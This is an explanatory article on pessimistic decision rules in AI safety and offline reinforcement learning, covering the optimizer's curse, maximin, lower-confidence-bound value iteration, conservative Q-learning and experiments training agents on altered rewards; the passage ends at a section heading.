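# Pessimism under uncertainty in AI safety: what conservative decision rules guarantee and where they fail

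## Choosing by the worst plausible case

In decision theory and AI safety research, pessimism means ranking actions by a low or worst-case estimate of their outcomes instead of a single best guess. A pessimistic decision-maker considers a range of possibilities, evaluates each action under the possibility least favorable to it, and chooses the one with the best result. The idea entered statistics around 1940 and economics in the 1980s. AI researchers have since built it into many designs for systems that must act on incomplete knowledge without doing serious damage.

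An agent, in this literature, is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions: a program steering a robot, say, or a language model writing a reply. Its policy is the rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula, in which later rewards count for less:

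$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the randomness in the world. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37% of an immediate one. The usual rule is to pick the policy with the highest $V$. This rule would be hard to fault if the agent knew $V$. In practice the agent has only an estimate of $V$, and the policy with the highest estimate may not be the one with the highest $V$.

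### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose an agent compares 100 options that all have a true value of 0. It estimates each one with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 100 will average about 2.5. The blog post *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) puts the average gap between the largest and smallest of 100 such draws at 5.015, and by symmetry the largest is on average half that distance above zero. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will therefore expect a value of about 2.5 and get 0.

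Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The average disappointment grows with the number of options, from 0.85 standard deviations for three to 1.54 for ten.

The optimizer's curse does not depend on normal distributions. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-line proof. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, because the highest estimate wins. The winner's true value is no higher than the truly best option's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero when the estimates are unbiased.

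The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values lie far apart, because noise then rarely changes which option looks best. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed their numbers for this case but not the pattern. The curse is also weaker when the estimates' errors are positively correlated. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is 75% if the errors are independent, but 50% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the average disappointment is zero.

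The agent with 100 worthless options was disappointed but lost nothing, because it had no better option. Real losses come when some estimates are much less reliable than others, since the least reliable ones have the best chance of ranking first. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an extreme example. An agent faces 1,000 options, each of which gives a reward of either 1 or 0. One option gives 1 on 99% of tries, and the agent has records of 10,000 tries of it. Each of the other 999 gives 1 on only 1% of tries, and the agent has seen each tried once. About ten of those single tries will have given 1 by luck, so those options have a perfect record. An agent that trusts the averages will almost certainly choose one of them over the option with a 99% record, and will earn 0.01 per try on average instead of 0.99.

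Buckman and colleagues also proved a general bound on what an agent loses by maximizing an estimate $\hat f$ in place of the true objective $f$. Write $x^*$ for the truly best option and $\hat x$ for the one with the highest estimate. In slightly simplified form:

$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\;\le\;\inf_{x}\big[f(x^*)-\hat f(x)\big]+\sup_{x}\big[\hat f(x)-f(x)\big]$$

The infimum is small if at least one good option has a score that is not far too low, so an agent that rates one good option about right can underrate nearly all the others and still do well. The supremum is small only if no option has a score that is far too high, so badly overrating a single bad option is enough to make the agent choose poorly.

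Smith and Winkler's own remedy for the curse is Bayesian. The decision-maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what the true values might be, and pulls each estimate toward it, more strongly when the estimate is noisy. If the true values come from a bell curve centered on zero and as wide as the distribution of errors, the corrected estimate is half the raw one. With the right prior, the curse disappears. Ben-Haim raises the practical question of where the decision-maker gets these distributions. An agent with no good way to get them can use a pessimistic rule instead.

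### The worst case over a set

The general rule is

$$\pi_{\text{pess}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\;V_m(\pi)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the uncertainty set, the collection of models, rewards or costs that the agent still takes seriously, and $V_m(\pi)$ is the value policy $\pi$ would have if model $m$ were true. It reads from the inside out. For each policy, find the model under which it does worst. Then choose the policy whose worst result is best.

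The mathematician Abraham Wald brought this rule, called maximin, into statistical decision theory. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, illustrates it with a table of payoffs for three alternatives under five scenarios:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

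Maximin picks A. An agent that thought the five scenarios equally likely would pick C, which averages 6.2 against 5.6 for A. Sniedovich describes maximin as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and Nature then picks the worst scenario for that move. The worst scenario is 4 for B but 3 for C, so a pessimist is not predicting one particular scenario.

Working through worst cases may look like a different activity from the caution of a bookkeeper who knocks something off every doubtful figure. It is the same activity. Say an agent estimates an option's value at 10 and thinks the error could be as large as 3. The uncertainty set is every value from 7 to 13, and the smallest member is 7. Subtracting a penalty of 3 from the estimate also gives 7. Ben-Haim derives the general version. If $\tilde v_i$ is the estimate for option $i$, $s_i$ is a typical size for its error, and $h$ is how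 many such errors the agent wants to guard against, then

$$\min\{v_i : |v_i-\tilde v_i|\le h\,s_i\}=\tilde v_i-h\,s_i$$

Conversely, any penalty on an estimate defines an interval below it, so a design that subtracts something for uncertainty has an uncertainty set even if its designers never wrote one down. When the penalty is large enough that the true value lies above the reduced estimate with high probability, statisticians call the reduced estimate a lower confidence bound. The equivalence also holds in problems with many steps. Buckman and colleagues point out that penalizing uncertainty at every step amounts to building a set of plausible environments from the data and planning against an adversary who picks among them.

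The size of $h$ can determine which option is chosen. Suppose the option estimated at 10 has a typical error of 2, and another option is estimated at 8 with a typical error of 0.5. At $h=1$ the reduced figures are 8 and 7.5, so the option with the higher estimate is chosen, but at $h=1.5$ they are 7 and 7.25, so the safer option is chosen.

The penalty also has to differ between options because, as Buckman and colleagues note, subtracting the same constant from every option doesn't change the ranking. With the 100 worthless options, whose errors all had the same spread, a pessimist would make the same choice as before and merely expect less from it. With the 1,000 options, whose errors differ enormously, a penalty that shrinks as an option is tried more often puts the well-tested option back on top.

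Suppose every option's true value lies within its margin of the estimate, and the agent picks the option with the highest lower bound. That option is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of the best option. So the agent loses at most the distance between the best option's true value and its lower bound, which is no more than twice the margin on that option. Errors about other options don't affect this limit. The guarantee is strong when the agent has good data on a good option. If the agent has barely seen the best option, the guarantee is nearly useless, and the agent may never choose that option.

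### Unknown models and known odds

Wald's table has no probabilities, but most real problems mix random factors with merely unknown ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a rule for such problems in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986 working paper; final version 1989). They began with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person can win $100 by guessing the color of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People tend not to care which color they bet on, but they prefer betting on urn A. No single probability for urn B can explain this preference, because if black has less than an even chance there, red has more, and betting on red from urn B should look better than either bet on urn A.

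Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that a person with too little information to form one prior considers a whole set $C$ of them, and values an act $f$ by its lowest expected utility over the set:

$$\min_{P\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

with $u$ measuring how much the person cares about each outcome. If the person thinks urn B might hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls, and cares about money in proportion to its amount, a bet on either color from it is worth $40 at worst, against $50 for urn A. They derived the rule from a short list of axioms about preferences, and showed that it supports Wald's criterion when $C$ is the set of distributions a statistician considers possible.

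This pessimism differs from ordinary risk aversion, which is a dislike of spread-out results when the odds are known. A risk-averse person might take a sure $45 over a fair coin toss for $100. Risk aversion cannot explain how people bet on Ellsberg's urns, because every bet there pays either $100 or nothing, and only the chance of winning differs. A pessimist can also be indifferent to risk, and would then take the coin toss over the sure $45, because the toss is worth $50 on average and its odds are known. Both formulas average over chance within each model, then take the minimum across models. If a designer instead listed every result of every coin toss as a separate scenario, the agent would judge each gamble by its losing outcome, however good the odds.

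Evidence can also reduce uncertainty about the odds, but not the randomness that remains when the odds are known. If you draw enough balls from urn B, putting each one back, the set of plausible mixtures shrinks until the pessimist treats urn B like urn A. But tossing a fair coin a million times doesn't make the next toss any more predictable.

Writers on AI safety do not always distinguish risk aversion from pessimism. Commenting on *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), Rohin Shah describes an agent that meets an unfamiliar kind of lava tile. A careful learning method leaves the agent unsure of the tile's reward, but the expected reward is still 0, so an agent that maximizes expected reward has no reason to walk around it. Shah says that avoiding the lava takes "risk-averse planning". The agent is unsure which reward function is correct, so in this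 report's terms, it needs pessimism. The example also shows that an agent can represent its own uncertainty perfectly well without acting more carefully.

An optimistic agent ranks options by their best plausible value, adding the margin that a pessimist subtracts. Buckman and colleagues note that the mathematics is nearly identical. With $h=1.5$, the optimist scores the uncertain option from the earlier comparison at 13 and the safer one at 8.75. This is a sensible way to explore, because either the uncertain option is good or trying it shrinks the interval and the agent moves on. An optimist that could keep playing the 1,000-option game would waste many tries on options with one lucky success and then settle on the right one. Optimism works only when mistakes do little harm and the agent can keep trying. Where a single mistake could be final, the pessimist is better placed, but it avoids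 the uncertain options and so never learns whether they are better than their worst plausible values.

### Four questions and two ways to fail

Pessimistic designs for AI vary a lot in their machinery. Four questions bring out how they differ:

1. What is uncertain? It may be how the world responds to actions, what the reward should have been, or which side effects people would mind. In the 1,000-option game it is the average payoff of each option.
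2. How wide is the set of possibilities the agent fears? Sniedovich warns against drawing a small neighborhood around a favored guess and calling the result robust, because the analysis ignores every state outside it.
3. What does the agent fall back on when no action looks acceptable? This fallback might be copying the behavior in its data, doing nothing, staying in a region known to be safe, or asking a human.
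4. Which assumption carries the guarantee? Usually part of it is that the truth lies somewhere inside the set. In the 1,000-option game the data must also cover at least one good option.

Most of the problems come from the width of the set of plausible cases, since a narrow set may leave out the truth and a wide one is expensive to guard against. Sniedovich gives the example of protecting a public facility from natural disasters. Full protection costs $12 million and prevents all damage. The next level down costs $6 million and prevents all damage in four scenarios out of five, but allows $7 million in damage in the fifth. A planner using maximin buys full protection, spending an extra $6 million in four scenarios to save $1 million in the other. Sniedovich compares this to an insurance premium. The comparison is fair, but people do turn down insurance at that kind of price.

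If the uncertainty set grows wider still, the agent may stop acting altogether. Freezing is the failure to do anything useful because every action looks bad under some possibility in the set. For example, a cook who hears that a guest has a dangerous food allergy, but not to what, might serve no dinner because any dish could contain the allergen. Sniedovich gives the formal counterpart: if an alternative must meet its requirements in every scenario, and none does, the problem has no solution. In a post, michaelcohen presents an agent that takes the minimum over its most probable models of the world, but admits that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it is safe.

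Gaming is the opposite problem, in which the agent acts freely and satisfies the letter of a conservative rule but still causes the harm the rule was meant to prevent. For example, suppose a company worried about waste requires a manager's signature on any purchase above $1,000. An employee who wants a $9,000 machine can split the order into ten invoices of $900. If the company lowered the limit to $500, the employee could split the order into more invoices.

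## Learning from a fixed dataset

The theory of pessimism is most developed in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from a fixed log of past decisions and cannot try out actions of its own. The log might hold a hospital's treatment records or many hours of human driving. Each entry lists the situation (called a state), the action someone took, the reward that followed and the next state.

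If an agent that can experiment overrates an action, it takes the action, gets less than it expected and lowers its estimate. An offline agent can't test its estimates this way, so its errors about rarely seen actions persist. These errors also spread, because agents usually estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards. If the dataset contains a single try of a bad action, and that try happened to turn out well, the agent overrates that action and every action leading to it, back to the start.

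Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, argue that the problem arises because the same data determine both the errors and the policy. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to whole sequences of actions, and almost any dataset will lack most possible sequences.

### A single choice

Suppose an agent must choose once between two actions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The log has 400 tries of action A, with a mean reward of 0.60, and 4 tries of action B, with a mean of 0.75. An agent that trusts the means picks B. A pessimist might subtract a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tries:

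| | Tries | Mean | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The pessimist picks A. The pessimist would have picked B if B's mean had stayed the same over 26 tries, because B's score would then have been just above 0.55.

The penalty has a square root because the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves the penalty. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the penalty $\sqrt{\log(2k/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $k$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability, set by the designer, that at least one estimate is off by more than its penalty. With two actions and $\delta$ at 5%, the penalty is about $1.48/\sqrt{n}$, which lowers the scores to 0.53 for A and 0.01 for B.

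For every log size of 500 entries or more, they also construct a problem in which an agent that picks the action with the highest mean loses almost 0.3 on average, even though the best action is expected to make up over 90% of the entries. The pessimist's loss on the same problems shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the log size.

### Many choices in a row

Jin and colleagues extend the rule to tasks with a fixed number of steps, $H$. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it does four things:

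1. It estimates the value of every action in every state, as the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state. It already has the next state's value, because it is working backwards. After the last step all values are 0.
2. It subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ for step $h$, state $s$ and action $a$.
3. It replaces impossible results. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a negative value becomes 0, and no value may exceed the number of steps left.
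4. In each state it picks the action with the highest result, and stores that result as the state's value for use one step earlier.

The backward pass lets the agent avoid entering poorly known states. Suppose the agent starts in a corridor with doors to two rooms and knows for certain which door leads where. The only action in the left room is A from the example above, and the only action in the right room is B. The left room has a pessimistic value of 0.55 and the right room 0.25, so the agent goes left.

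The guarantee needs penalties that are large enough. With high probability, every penalty must be at least as large as the error in the estimate it applies to, for all states, actions and steps at once. Then the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The average is over the states and actions that the best policy would encounter. For a single choice, the loss was at most twice the margin on the best option. Here it is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. If the penalty is 0.05 at each of ten steps along that path, the agent loses at most 1 point out of a possible 10. Penalties on actions off the path do not affect this bound.

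Counting tries works only when the same states recur. For larger problems, Jin and colleagues describe each state-action pair by a list of features, $\varphi$, and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The penalty becomes $\beta\sqrt{\varphi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\varphi}$, where $\beta$ sets the overall size and the matrix $\Lambda$ summarizes the features in the log. The penalty is small if the log has many entries with similar features, even if the exact state never appears there. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$.

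The theorem's guarantee holds no matter how the data collector chose actions, even adversarially, as long as the log comes from the environment in which the agent will act. A policy learned from one hospital's records has no such guarantee at another hospital with different patients. The theorem also assumes that the logged rewards are correct.

VI-LCB, short for value iteration with lower confidence bounds, does the same job for tasks with no fixed end, where later rewards count for less. Chi and colleagues describe a version that first builds a table of how often each action led from each state to each other state. It then sets all values to 0 and repeats one update until they settle:

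$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')-b(s,a),\;0\Big\}$$

Here $\hat P$ is the table, $b$ is the penalty, and $\hat V(s')$ is the highest $\hat Q$ among the actions in state $s'$. At the end, the agent takes the action with the highest $\hat Q$ in each state. The penalty depends on the number of tries and on how much the values of the possible next states vary. If an action always leads to states of about the same value, the agent needs few tries to know what the action is worth, and the penalty shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. An action that never appears in the log gets the largest possible penalty, which lowers its $\hat Q$ to 0, the lowest value any action could have.

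### Coverage of one good policy

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure how well a log covers the best policy's path with a single number:

$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

where $d^*(s,a)$ is the share of its time that the best policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of such entries in the log. If the best policy produced the log, $C^*$ is 1. If the best policy spends 10% of its time on something that makes up 1% of the log, $C^*$ is at least 10. If the log leaves out something the best policy does, $C^*$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

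The 1,000-option game from the previous section shows how much weaker this requirement is than covering every option. The log held 10,000 tries of the good option and one of each of the 999 others, so the good option's share of the log gives $C^*=1.1$. If an agent needed the same coverage for every option, the number would be 10,999. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, in the single-choice case, the pessimist does nearly as well as any policy the log covers, so the reference policy doesn't have to be the best one.

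Buckman and colleagues compare the two kinds of agent directly. Write $g(\pi)$ for how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best one, and $u(\pi)$ for the margin of error on its estimated value. An agent that subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the full penalty loses at most

$$\min_{\pi}\big[g(\pi)+(1+\alpha)\,u(\pi)\big]+(1-\alpha)\max_{\pi}u(\pi)$$

With $\alpha=0$, the agent trusts its estimates from the log without adjusting for uncertainty, and the last term is the uncertainty about the least understood policy. Two actions in each of 100 states give about $10^{30}$ policies, so some will be very poorly understood. Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks come close to this worst case, because good policies are rare and most policies have uncertain values, so an agent that overrates several policies will probably pick a bad one. With $\alpha=1$, the last term vanishes, and the log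 only has to be informative about one good policy.

This bound is always lowest at $\alpha=1$, because no policy's uncertainty can exceed the maximum across policies. Buckman and colleagues nevertheless put the best setting between 0 and 1. The bound describes the worst case, and on an ordinary problem a fully pessimistic agent gives up value for protection it may not need.

A pessimistic agent can also do better than one that imitates the log. Suppose the log has a few expert runs among many random ones. The imitator learns mostly from the random runs. The pessimistic agent can use the rewards to find the expert's runs, and the random data do it little harm.

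### How much data a pessimist needs

Theorists compare algorithms by the number of log entries that suffice to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's value. For their version of VI-LCB, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved a figure of $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$, where $S$ is the number of states, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, brought it down to

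$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, that is 10,000 times fewer entries. They also proved that no algorithm can do with substantially fewer, so the rate is optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors. Some earlier algorithms had reached the same rate, but only once the log passed an enormous threshold, which Li and colleagues' version doesn't have. For one earlier algorithm, with 1,000 states and $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is on the order of 10 trillion entries, even for a log that the best policy produced.

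The number of actions can affect the formula only through $C^*$. The size of the log can grow with the number of states, while the table of transitions grows with the square of that number. The agent may therefore find a good policy even when most of its table is badly wrong, because only the part that a good policy uses has to be right.

The theory is a good guide to how the penalty should shrink as data accumulate, but not to how large it should be. Chi and colleagues suggest 144 as a possible value for one constant inside the square root of the penalty. With that value, the main term of the penalty is about 55 standard errors for a log of a million entries with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$. A penalty that large would hide most real differences between actions in any log of ordinary size.

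### Whether other rules do just as well

The guarantees so far limit what a pessimist can lose, but they don't show that an optimist must lose more. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied this question for a single choice among several actions in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They scored each action by its observed mean plus $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times it was tried. Setting $\alpha$ to $-1$ gives the penalty from the two-action example, 0 uses the mean alone, and a positive number adds a bonus that is larger for rarely tried actions. With the number of tries of each action held fixed, they compared each rule's largest possible loss on any problem. The pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules all came within a logarithmic factor of the best that any rule can achieve.

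The two-action example shows why. Suppose A's true value is 0.60. If B's is 0.90, the pessimist loses 0.30 by picking A. If B's is 0.30, the other two rules lose 0.30 by picking B. Four tries are too few to tell these cases apart reliably, so every rule has a bad case. Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule can stay close to the best achievable result on every problem.

Xiao and colleagues presented this as a challenge to earlier claims that pessimism is optimal, including those of Jin and colleagues. But the two sides consider the worst case over different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues include problems in which the log has barely any tries of the best action, where a pessimist has no advantage. Rashidinejad and colleagues exclude those problems by limiting $C^*$. Among the remaining problems, an agent that trusts the means can keep losing almost 0.3 however long the log is,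 while the pessimist's loss goes to zero as the log grows.

Xiao and colleagues found two reasons to prefer pessimism, one of which is how often it does better than optimism. A pessimist does well if at least one good action has many tries. An optimist needs many tries of all the bad actions, or it will pick a bad one with few tries. Suppose the log has a huge number of tries for five of ten actions, picked at random, and one try for each of the others. The bound on the pessimist's loss is then smaller than the bound on the optimist's in at least 99.6% of cases. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, so they also ran simulations, and the share of problems on which the pessimist did best approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

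Pessimism also does better under a different criterion. Xiao and colleagues divide the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when told which action is best. For the pessimist, this ratio stays below a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the dataset's size. For the optimist and the agent that trusts the means, it can exceed that bound by any factor. A pessimist therefore does badly only if the dataset contains little information about the best action's value.

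That criterion suits a log of decisions by people who were mostly good at their jobs, but it is much less suited to a collection of accident reports, where the best actions may hardly appear. Xiao and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 actions in which the best action was rare in the log and the others were common. The optimistic algorithm performed best, but only because it chose an action it had almost no data on.

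### Conservative Q-learning

The algorithms above need a count of tries or a list of suitable features. A robot with continuous joint angles never visits exactly the same state twice, and its designers usually estimate values with a neural network. The best-known pessimistic method for this setting is conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng’s Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write its training objective as

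$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

where $D$ is the log, $\pi$ is the policy the agent is learning, and $y$ is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The first term fits the values to the log. The second pushes down the values of actions the policy favors and pushes up the values of actions in the log. Where policy and log agree, the two pushes cancel.

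If $Q$ were a plain table with one entry per state and action, the objective would be lowest at

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where $\hat\beta(a\mid s)$ is the share of entries for state $s$ in which the log shows action $a$. Take $\alpha=1$ and a policy that chooses evenly between two actions. If one action makes up 10% of the log and the other 90%, the rare action loses 4 points and the common one gains 0.44. An action missing from the log would fall without limit. Averaged over the policy's own choices the change is never upward, and Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough $\alpha$ the learned value of a state lies below its true value.

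The penalty depends on the share of tries an action received, but in theory it should depend on the number. An action tried 10 times out of 100 gets the same penalty as one tried 10,000 times out of 100,000, although the second is much better understood. Buckman and colleagues similarly criticize methods that penalize any departure from the policy that produced the log, because these methods may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data.

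D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks, includes six in which a simulated robot must find its way through a maze. Conservative Q-learning totals 303.6 points on these tasks in the early published scores that Kim and Oh collect, compared with 120.0 for plain imitation in Kim and Oh's own runs. But conservative Q-learning scored only about 15 points on each of the two largest mazes.

By 2026, conservative Q-learning served mainly as a baseline for newer methods. Kim and Oh reran it on fifteen simulated running, hopping and walking tasks, where it scored a total of 1,010.2, compared with 744.1 for imitation and 1,252.1 for their own method. Their method keeps the conservative objective but computes $y$ from several consecutive steps of the log. This pulls the estimates toward the value of the policy that produced the log, so a smaller $\alpha$ is enough. Their method did worse on one small maze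 with varied data, scoring 68.6 against conservative Q-learning's published score of 84.0.

### Too much pessimism

In the single-choice case, Rashidinejad and colleagues note that as the penalty grows, the agent ends up choosing the most common action in the log. If the best action makes up more than half the log, this rule works very well, and its expected loss shrinks exponentially as the log grows. Otherwise it can fail completely. They proved that no single setting of their penalty is ideal for both kinds of log. In algorithms that replace negative values with 0, too large a penalty can reduce every action's value to 0, leaving the agent with no basis for choosing.

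Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, measured the cost of a badly chosen penalty. UNIQ trains several value networks on the same log and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. It subtracts $\kappa$ times this disagreement from the values it learns from. Upadhyay tried the same $\kappa$ on four D4RL tasks. The logs for three of them come from a moderately skilled policy, and the "replay" log holds everything such a policy did while it was still learning:

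| $\kappa$ | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Hopper, replay | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 |

A penalty of 1 gave the best score on the hopper's ordinary log but sharply reduced the score on the same robot's replay log. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Scores on the replay log also vary a lot between experiments. The full system scored 59.3 in this set and 101.6 in Upadhyay's main comparison. Still, a fall from 58.1 to 13.7 is hard to attribute to chance alone, especially as the score stayed low at $\kappa=2$.

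UNIQ adapts its caution to each state. It values a state by a weighted average over the actions in the log, giving more weight to better actions, but less so where the networks disagree. It judges how large a disagreement is by conformal calibration, which means it keeps a fifth of the log out of training, measures the errors in its value estimates on that data, and finds a threshold that most of those errors stay below. It then divides the disagreement in every state by this threshold. Without this calibration, the score on the replay log fell from 59.3 to 16.1.

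Across nine tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on and 78.3 for conservative Q-learning. A method with many more networks and no such calibration reached 92.9 but used about ten times the memory. UNIQ does not choose $\kappa$ automatically. Upadhyay set it separately for each task using held-out data. For the hopper's replay log, the chosen value was 0, which turns off that part of the penalty.

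Every method in this family is hard to tune. Kim and Oh note that conservative Q-learning is very sensitive to its $\alpha$. On a benchmark, a designer can try several values and run each resulting policy in the simulator, but a hospital can't test five treatment policies on patients to see which penalty was right. Held-out data avoid the need for such tests, but the statistical guarantee for UNIQ's threshold covers only new entries that resemble the log. Because UNIQ applies the same threshold everywhere, there is also no guarantee for any particular state. A learned policy may take the agent to states that the log hardly contains, where the size of the penalty matters most and held-out entries from the same log provide little evidence about what it should be.

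## What pessimistic agents learn from wrong rewards

The guarantees for offline agents assume that the logged rewards are correct. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the true rewards in 30 datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards times −1, then trained agents on the altered data with ordinary offline algorithms. Many agents still learned the intended task, and a few did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

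They trained about 16,000 agents in all, using five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are pessimistic by design, judging a policy by low value estimates that still fit the logged data. Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning are popular with practitioners, though implicit Q-learning has no explicit penalty for uncertainty. The decision transformer predicts the next action from the preceding steps and a target for the total reward, and does not explicitly maximize reward.

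Half the datasets were D4RL logs of three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". Each robot has logs from a random policy, a moderately skilled one ("medium") and an expert, plus a replay log and a mixture of medium and expert data. The other half came from Meta-World, where a robot arm does tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons.

### Scores with the wrong reward

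The hopper's true reward is a point for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small charge for effort. An episode ends when the hopper falls, or after 1,000 steps. These are ATAC's scores on seven of the logs, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100:

| Log | Imitation | True reward | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
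| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The strangest result is in the top row, where the agent trained on the negated reward kept the hopper upright for 998 steps on average, compared with 457 in the log. That reward takes away a point for every step the hopper stays upright, so falling over quickly would have been an easy way to limit the loss.

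In the medium logs for the hopper and walker, runs end early because the robot falls, so longer runs are better. The half-cheetah never falls, and all its runs last 1,000 steps. Training on the half-cheetah with wrong rewards scored about the same as imitation on the medium log and much worse on the mixed log. ATAC reached expert level on the expert logs of all three robots, whatever the reward.

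Agents that learn by trial and error seem to have much less protection from wrong rewards. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports that subtracting 1 from every reward cut the hopper's true return by about 30% to 42%. The subtraction cancels the point the hopper gets for staying upright.

Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of pessimism for each dataset and each kind of reward and kept the one with the best true score, which makes the results for wrong rewards look better than they otherwise would. Someone who had only the wrong reward couldn't select a setting this way, and the choice may matter. On the hopper's medium log, the best setting for ATAC with zero rewards was 100 times the best setting with negated rewards.

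They also removed the falls from the hopper and walker logs before training on wrong rewards, but not for the true-reward scores above. This explains most of the gap on the hopper's random log, where ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with zeros. With the falls removed, it scored 18.8 with the true reward. The removal explains less on the medium log, where ATAC then scored 88.1 with the true reward and still did better with zeros.

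On the walker's medium log, conservative Q-learning's score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zeros. In the same check, it scored only 2.1 with the true reward once the falls were gone. Li and colleagues suspect unstable training, but whatever the cause, the drop to 2.0 is weak evidence of how sensitive the algorithm is to its reward.

On Meta-World, ATAC's success rate averaged over the 15 tasks was 73% with the true reward, 72% with zero rewards and 71% with negated rewards. Imitation also averaged 71%, so even the true reward improved little on imitation on average. Results varied widely between tasks. On peg insertion, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the negated one, compared with 58% for imitation.

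### Why the agent stays inside the data

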